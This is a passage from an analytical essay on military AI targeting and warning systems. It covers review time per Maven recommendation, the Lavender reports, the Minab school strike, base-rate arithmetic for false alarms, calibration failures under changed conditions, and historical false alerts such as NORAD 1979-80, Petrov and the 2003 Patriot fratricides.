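All this is evidence of faster processing. The share of workable plans is the closest thing to a measure of outcomes, but it reflects whether Air Force evaluators judged a plan workable, not how the plan turned out. It also describes only what the software proposed. The published figures don't show how often crews picked a bad option or rejected a good one, which is what matters for review.

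Later rounds have added little measurable evidence. In May 2026 the Air Force chained three kinds of tool, and a captain said his team now finished five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of a further round that summer, claims faster decisions but gives no figures.

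### How many minutes for each recommendation?

If software produces many more recommendations and the number of reviewers stays the same, each recommendation gets less attention. Twenty reviewers, as many people as in the 18th Airborne's cell, would have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, between them if they each worked 12 hours without a break. That would give them 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations, but less than three minutes for each of 5,000.

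An article in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. This second-hand figure describes capacity, not actual use. Probasco writes that army leaders want an even higher rate, with firing units making 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

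A reviewer with 14 minutes can compare this year's satellite image with an old one, look up what is at the address and ask a colleague, but a reviewer with 72 seconds can check that the coordinates match the database entry and perhaps little else. All these times halve if the rules require two people to look at every case.

A sensible team would spend more time on hard cases than on routine ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases are routine and take five minutes each, which uses 75 of the 240 hours. The other 165 hours leave 99 minutes for each of the 100 hard cases, which would be a thorough review by most standards. But the team would have to know beforehand which cases are hard, and an outdated database entry looks routine.

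The calculation also leaves out work done before a war. Staffs draw up and check many fixed targets months ahead, so dividing the first day's 1,000 strikes on Iran by the number of people on shift that day doesn't show how much human review each strike received.

The software does not require reviews to be short. If Cukor's figures are even roughly right, automating data collection frees a great deal of time for review, and the same 20 people with only 100 recommendations would have 144 minutes for each. Reviews get shorter when commanders use the time saved to attack more targets, as they did in Iran.

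### Twenty seconds: Lavender and Gospel

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns the Israeli army in Gaza. The army used one system, Gospel, to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and another, Lavender, to list suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that a check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90% of the time.

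The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the conditions set by law and the army's own directives.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they emphasize instead the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, meaning how sure the system had to be before the army would treat someone as a target. But they discuss this in a single footnote and say that the controversy lies outside their paper, so it hardly settles the matter. The opposing account comes from six officers, whom the public can't question.

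The two explanations would call for different remedies. If haste was the problem, more reviewers would help. A team of 20 would need 37 twelve-hour days to review 37,000 names at 14.4 minutes each, but only a little over ten hours at 20 seconds each. If commanders had decided that 90% accuracy was good enough, about 3,700 people on a list of that size would not belong there, and a reviewer with plenty of time might still approve most of them because the evidence met the standard the army had set. Both explanations could be true, since a commander who has accepted a 10% error rate has little reason to require a slow review.

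### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. Senior officials intended in mid-October to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

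The main account of the inquiry's findings comes from officials involved in it who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with out-of-date intelligence, a rushed schedule and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. They described an accumulation of small failures, with no single decisive mistake. Several other outlets have repeated the finding, but they rely on the same reporting, so it has no independent confirmation yet.

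The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall separating it from the rest of the compound went up between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had a playground and its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

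In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but much of this work took minutes before the attack on Iran. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's report. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site.

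If the officials are right, this was automation bias, because staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. The company may be right about the software, but its reply also suggests that some staff were relying on a check Maven was never meant to perform. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

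Former military officials instead blamed stale data kept by humans, Semafor reported in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor pointed out that a reviewer who had the old record and did not compare new satellite images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt it. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, guessed much the same. The reporting does not show that any AI system chose the school by itself.

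The stale record could have led to the same strike with no AI involved. Maven may have contributed by speeding up the process, which took away hours in which someone might have compared the photographs, and by making the work look thorough, which gave staff a reason to think the comparison had been made. It will be hard to judge how much either mattered until the Pentagon publishes its report. Striking more targets would have made such an error more likely in any case, and a commentary in Lawfare argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. If one database entry in 200 is out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets may well make no mistakes as a result, while a force that strikes 1,000 should expect about five.

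### If every target is lawful

More reviewers and better data would reduce wrong strikes, but the legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany make an argument that applies even if every recommendation is correct. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that the laws of war forbid some attacks and permit others but never require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually held back, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find and strike every target. Software that finds targets in bulk removes much of this limit on capacity. In his illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

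The rule of proportionality would not stop total civilian deaths from growing. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and an army applies it to one attack at a time. If one civilian is expected to die for every two strikes, and the military advantage justifies this risk in every case, 100 strikes would kill about 50 civilians and 18,000 would kill about 9,000, with no breach of the law.

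Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule for attacks that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such an attack illegal if civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or could allow these attacks only on high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by moving more of its soldiers in among civilians. An army could also avoid the stricter rule by understating its software's role in an attack.

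He says the argument is theoretical, though he has run an experiment on whether people defer to the software, which found no automation bias. He also raises the objection that in a bitter urban war, an army without such software might still attack as widely as its staff could manage.

The history of target lists gives that reply some support. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to prepare 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Rudaw. The report is second-hand, and Sankar's company sells an alternative to that process. But if he is roughly right, a government that starts early enough can prepare 1,000 targets without AI. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the schedule for the Iran campaign was compressed because the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming assault.

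The reply is weaker once a war has begun and the prepared list runs out. Such software then lets an army carry on when it would otherwise have to slow down or hit places it knows less about. The pace in Iran fell from more than 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of about 320 a day over the next 37 days. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, US forces were not held back by the supply of targets. They may have run short of aircraft and missiles, or their commanders may have turned down targets that they could lawfully have struck, which is the restraint that Shereshevsky and Shany fear losing. The published counts don't include the targets that commanders declined, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

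## Why are most alarms about rare attacks false?

When the Pathfinder program began to process all the data from the northern radars instead of about 2%, it also took in about 50 times as many harmless objects, each of which could set off a false alarm. A system that examines everything will raise more false alarms than an equally accurate one that examines a sample, and staff have to deal with all of them. The share of alarms that are true depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, and the base rate usually matters most when attacks are rare.

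### 99% accurate and 1% right

Call the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. If the system examines N events, such as radar tracks, then pN of them are threats, and it raises alarms for hpN of those. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and it raises alarms for f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

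Suppose a system raises an alarm for 99% of threats and 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is a threat. A million events will include 100 threats, and the system will raise an alarm for 99 of them. It will also raise false alarms for 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, or 9,999 of them. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, just under 1%, will be true.

Raising the hit rate would hardly improve precision. If the system caught every threat, it would add one true alarm to the 99, and precision would still be about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, but it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% before half the alarms were true, and to about 0.001% before nine in ten were.

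It is also hard to prove that a system is that good. A system that raises no false alarms in 300 harmless test events could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm, and those events would have to resemble the ones the system will encounter in service.

An alarm that is probably false is still informative. In the example, it raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which could easily justify pointing a satellite at the spot but not firing a missile at it. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance by about the same factor, since only one of the 989,902 events without an alarm is a threat.

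An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If war is close and one event in 100 is a threat, the share of alarms that are real rises from 1% to 50% with no change to the system. But nobody knows the base rate of surprise attacks, so a commander has to guess it. A commander who already fears the opponent will guess high and trust the alarm too much.

### What a second sensor adds

The odds method from the section on sensor fusion shows how much a second sensor helps. This alarm goes off for 99% of threats and 1% of harmless events, so each alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and one alarm raises them to about 1 to 101. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds become 99 to 101, a probability of about 49.5%. An alarm from a third such sensor would raise the probability to about 99%.

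Requiring alarms from two sensors means missing more real threats. If each sensor catches 99% of threats, about 98% will trigger both, a small loss, but if each catches 90%, only 81% will trigger both.

These figures hold only if a false alarm from the first sensor doesn't make one from the second more likely. A second sensor that shares the first one's fault adds no information, like the border post that repeated the radar crew's report, so the probability stays at 1%. Even if only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a burst of interference, the probability of a threat after two alarms drops from 49.5% to about 8%.

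The designers of the US missile-warning system therefore chose sensors that rely on different physics. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then track the missile itself. Something hot on the ground might resemble a launch in the satellite data, but the radar would have nothing to track. The equipment that carries warnings to the screens must also be separate. In June 1980 a single faulty circuit at NORAD sent false missile counts to more than one command post, so a second post's screen could not confirm the first.

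### Where to set the threshold

The system gives each event a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Threats tend to score higher than harmless events, but the two groups' scores overlap. So, as with the cut-off in image recognition, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off.

For example, suppose harmless events score 0 on average and threats score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of three standard deviations between the averages measures how well the sensor can tell the groups apart, and it stays the same wherever the designer puts the threshold.

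| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 1 event in 10,000 is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 16% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.003% | 33% |

At the strictest setting, a third of the alarms are true, but the system misses 84% of the attacks. Only a better sensor, with a wider gap between the groups, can improve both columns at once. The 99% system in the earlier example would need a gap of about 4.7.

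The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are. If the chance of a threat after a reading is q, raising an alarm has an expected harm of (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm, and staying silent has an expected harm of q times the harm of a miss. So the system should raise an alarm when the odds of a threat, q/(1 − q), exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

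Those odds are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often threats produce such a reading than harmless events do. Rearranging gives the rule: raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one event in 10,000 is a threat, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999 to justify an alarm. That puts the threshold at about 4.6 on the scale in the table, and the system catches only 6% of threats. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed 10. The threshold drops to about 2.3 and the system catches 77% of threats, but more than 99% of its alarms are false.

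A designer who fears a miss can therefore be right to accept a system whose alarms are nearly always false. Hart and Goldwater call the same trade-off a continuing problem in missile warning, where sensors must be sensitive enough to detect every launch but not so sensitive that they overwhelm the staff.

Detection software can be useful even when most of its detections are wrong. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of an early version's detections in Somalia were wrong. But during one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

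The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. Waking a duty officer does almost no harm, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of attack may justify it. Launching a counter-attack at a country that has not attacked could do as much harm as missing a real attack, or more. No single threshold suits both responses, so it makes sense to have several levels of alert, each with a stricter test than the one below it.

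### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot air-defence batteries faced the base-rate problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

If the software had mistaken 0.1% of those flights for missiles (an assumed rate), it would have raised 41 false alerts. Adding one alert for each of the nine real missiles makes 50 alerts, 82% of them false.

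The board's public summary doesn't give the actual rate, but it reports that Patriot units fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. Two wrong firings in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about 0.005%. But the Patriots also fired at all nine missiles, so two of the 11 targets, or nearly one in five, were friendly.

Counting errors per flight also makes the task look easier than it was, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. The board put the number of possible observations in the millions. If all of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three mistakes.

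According to the board, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks. It might work worse in a war with few enemy missiles, because false alerts would make up a larger share of all alerts. With 1,000 enemy missiles instead of nine, the assumed 0.1% error rate would still produce 41 false alerts, but about 96% of all alerts would be true.

### 3,703 conferences and no attack

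Governments rarely publish how often their attack warnings are false, but the US has done so for its missile-warning system from January 1979 to June 1980. Whenever the data were unusual, officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to compare their data. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months, or nearly seven a day. The causes included changes to the sensors and natural events that resembled a launch.

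The command posts held another 147 conferences to assess detections that might have threatened North America, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. They went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, four times. The last level is a missile attack conference, which includes the president, and none had ever been held by the time of the report in October 1980.

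*How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a Harvard Crimson article by Phillips, gives slightly higher figures of 148 possible threats and five threat assessment conferences. The senators' yearly figures for possible threats add up to 147. Their list of conferences omits Phillips's fifth, the alert of 6 June 1980, which occurred while NORAD was reproducing a fault to find its cause.

None of the 147 possible threats that conferences were called to evaluate was an attack. Even if one had been, less than 1% of the conferences would have concerned a real attack. Better sensors would have prevented only some of the four most serious alerts. Two came from false data inside the computer and communications systems, and in a third, the sensors had correctly detected Soviet missiles that a submarine force had launched in training.

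Each level had a stricter test than the one before and led to a more serious response. About one possible threat in 37 reached the senior officers, and none reached the president. This is good evidence that the staff could dismiss false alarms, but it doesn't show how reliably they would have recognised a real attack, since there wasn't one. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

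### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly to new alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this effect in 138 students who had to respond to alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

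Matching in this way works poorly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers 75% of them at random will be right about 63% of the time and miss a quarter of the real events the system detected. A person who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time and miss none of those events.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range with students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The alarm went off for 80% of faulty products and 40% of good ones. The researchers changed how common faults were, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90% even though the alarm's sensitivity stayed the same. By the second round, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 students whose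 alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

Some of this behaviour was a reasonable response to the scoring, not a bias. The students earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each error of either kind. When 90% of alarms were false, ignoring them all earned the most points and left the students more time for their other work. In air defence, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, so the same habit could be disastrous.

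This complicates the threshold rule, which assumes that someone acts on the alarm. Suppose a system designed to avoid misses catches 99% of threats, but the crew answers only 16% of its alarms, as these students did. The crew then responds to about 16% of threats. A stricter system that caught only 80% of threats would protect them better if they answered nearly every alarm.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 other students check an alarm against accurate data before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't do their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. When 90% of alarms were true, only 87% of these decisions were correct, because many students acted on the alarm without checking.

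A third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth, extra work did affect how people responded. Checking also reduced how much students got done on their other task. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 for those who couldn't.

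The participants were students in a laboratory, with perfect data to check alarms against and only a few euros at stake. A crew may not have such data, or eight seconds to spare. Still, the experiments suggest that people can tolerate a very high share of false alarms if they have a quick way to check which are true.

### Why stated confidence fails in unfamiliar conditions

A confidence score beside each alarm can help the crew decide which alarms to look at first, but only if the scores are calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object-detection research, defines a detector as calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. The review notes that calibration often breaks when conditions change.

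One reason is the low base rate, which is the share of cases that are real attacks. Suppose a program learned from equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks, and it gives a new picture a score of 0.9. That score means a 90% chance of a tank, which is right if half of all pictures contain one. In a region where only one picture in 10,000 does, the same evidence means a chance of less than 0.1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local base rate, but for rare attacks they usually don't.

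New conditions can also make the evidence misleading. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that on the second sensor's data the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

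His account is one anecdote, with no published sample size. It is unclear whether the average confidence was 90% or the program was confident in 90% of cases. But the cause he gave is plausible, because armed forces have many pictures of some things from one angle and very few from any other. As the article points out, pedestrians are much easier to photograph for a self-driving car than Chinese or Russian missiles are for a military system.

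*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 16 image-recognition models, about half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures. The researchers tested the models on four sets of such pictures, then added artificial clouds. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Almost all the models became overconfident, and those trained on satellite or aerial pictures became more overconfident than the general-purpose ones.

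The usual remedies for overconfidence did little. The researchers adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy on clean images, but under moderate cloud the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the satellite-trained group stayed at about 40 percentage points. They also discarded each model's least confident 10% of answers. This improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the damage to the images increased, because too many wrong answers had high confidence scores. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

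The clouds were synthetic and the models were not looking for weapons, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a military system. But 16 different models failed under the same clouds, which suggests that adding a second program is not like adding a second independent sensor. If both programs examine the same obscured photograph, they are likely to err together.

Radar can see through cloud, but recognising objects in radar images is similarly unreliable in new surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 96.8% of the time in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% of the time in new ones. A network trained on the same images with the vehicle blanked out still named the right type 75.6% of the time in familiar scenes. It could do so only by using the background,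 which doesn't help in new scenes.

Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looked down. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

Gaps in the training data caused worse errors when they affected only some vehicle types. In one test, the network had seen 30 types from the test angle and the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and labeled nearly 90% of their images as one of the 30. When it had seen no types from the test angle, it was correct 22% of the time. Shaya calls these results confident misidentifications, although the study reports the network's labels, not its confidence scores. Either way, the operator would see the name of a known vehicle and no sign of a gap in the training data.

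Maven had similar trouble in the field, Manson said in an interview with The Wire China about her book. Its software had become good enough in the desert, but its accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine it failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the software retrained. Manson points out that this took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. The problem is worse for early warning, which has to work before there are any images of the new war to train on.

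A threshold tuned in peacetime can also fail. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that set their detectors' thresholds on familiar data and kept them in new conditions. It concludes that neither method could guarantee the miss rate there. In one of the studies, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects, so a crew might notice only a lack of alerts.

Safeguards that don't rely on the program's own confidence are more promising. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image, which operators already know, with the angles in the training data for every candidate vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the difference is large. Lehmann and colleagues point to tools that measure how far the program's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images, but they say it is still unclear whether such tools improve the calibration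 of predictions.

An opponent can also create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. Defense One's article mentions false data as one way to exploit a program that is confidently wrong. The calculations in this section treat errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an enemy will look for situations where errors are most likely and may try to deceive several sensors at once. Error rates measured in peacetime may therefore not hold on the day of an attack, and two sensors may not fail independently.

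## What happened when warning systems and their operators went wrong?

Investigators have published detailed findings on a few cases in which a military system gave false information or its crew misread correct information. The people involved believed the danger was real, a condition that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. The sample is skewed, though, because governments investigate disasters but rarely record errors that crews caught in time. Most of the equipment followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning.

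### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off in response. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

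Robert Gates, a White House staff member at the time and later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the news reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Brzezinski was first told of about 250 missiles and then, in a second call, of 2,200. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski himself, but the hour and the rising numbers would fit an alert in June 1980 at least as well, so one of them may have merged the two alerts.

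GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced the alert to test data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. The data came from software that was simulating a Soviet attack to test the computers, and it somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then got a separate $16 million test centre so that such tests would no longer have to run on the live system.

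This alert ended because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The display alone would have been little help in recognizing the false alarm, since the programmers had designed the simulation to resemble a real attack.

### Zeros that turned into twos

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of an attack. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down. More false missile warnings then appeared, first at SAC and later at the Pentagon.

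Within minutes, officers at every command post believed the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference procedure also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

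The cause was a failing chip worth 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their computers were sending. On 6 June, they were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false warnings recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

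NORAD took the missile numbers out of the line-check message, added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and gave its staff a screen showing what they were transmitting. SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

### How close did the American alerts come to war?

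Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, although popular accounts often present these nights as narrow escapes. The machines produced false information, people recognised it as false, and nobody did anything irreversible. Starting a bomber's engines helps it survive an attack, but senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before it could leave on a nuclear mission. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect another false alert someday but argued that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable act.

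GAO wrote seven months later that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". But GAO was reviewing computers and purchasing, and it didn't explain how the crisis would have started.

The National Security Archive summarises more developed objections. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same alert might have led officers to launch the bombers, or do worse, if it had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, points out that in the late 1970s American war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way, which weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first. After the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to seeing American forces go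 on alert, a US defence official could only hope that the Soviets had good safeguards as well.

Hart and Goldwater are convincing about what happened on those nights, but their evidence doesn't answer Sagan's objection, which is about crises. In 1980, the officers already believed a surprise attack was very unlikely, and their sensors detected no missiles. In a crisis, they would have thought an attack more likely, and if the Soviets had test-launched a missile, the sensors would have detected a real launch. The alerts are therefore good evidence that the risk was low in peacetime, but not that it would have been low in a crisis.

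### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations were very bad. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer by training, was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow.

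Petrov doubted the report because he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would have stayed below the radars' horizon for several more minutes. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm and waited. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

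Most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years later, after a retired Soviet general had revealed the incident. Petrov said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He had no power to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as real, more senior officers would have had to decide whether to believe it, and the radars would soon have shown no missiles. He certainly spared those officers a few very dangerous minutes, but the evidence doesn't show that he saved the world by himself, as is often claimed.

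In 1980, American officers could check a faulty display against working sensors. Petrov's false signal came from a sensor, so he had to judge whether the attack made sense. That test would have given him no reason to doubt a more plausible false alarm, such as one showing 2,200 missiles, as the 1979 simulation apparently did.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) diving towards the battery. On 2 April, other Patriot equipment classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In both cases the soldiers believed they were under missile attack. Patriot missiles hit both aircraft, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot.

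Both aircraft should have been recognisable as friendly. Air defenders use IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a radar sends a coded radio signal and equipment on friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed very poorly in the war. It also found that batteries had poor links to other radars and to aircraft that could have corrected them, and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software of a largely automatic system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that the board described a "Swiss cheese" accident, in which every safeguard has holes and the holes happen to line up.

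The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, found that the aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning to the pilots. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor connection to headquarters. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, although the crew only needed to consider those Iraq might have. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had covered general threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

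None of these failures alone explains the deaths. A working IFF reply would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, and a narrower definition might have saved it even without IFF.

### When a person always agrees

Patriot can fire by itself, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, in which the software recommends a target and a person has to approve the shot. In those cases, a person approved firing at a friendly aircraft.

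John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, studied Patriot crews after these losses. He concluded that a semi-automatic system operated by a badly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system". The crew can refuse a recommendation but has no independent reason to, so it approves whatever the software proposes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. A crew that catches nine out of ten of these mistakes will fire at one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If the crew instead approves every recommendation, it will fire at one in 1,000, the same rate as the software alone, and its review will only add a few seconds of delay.

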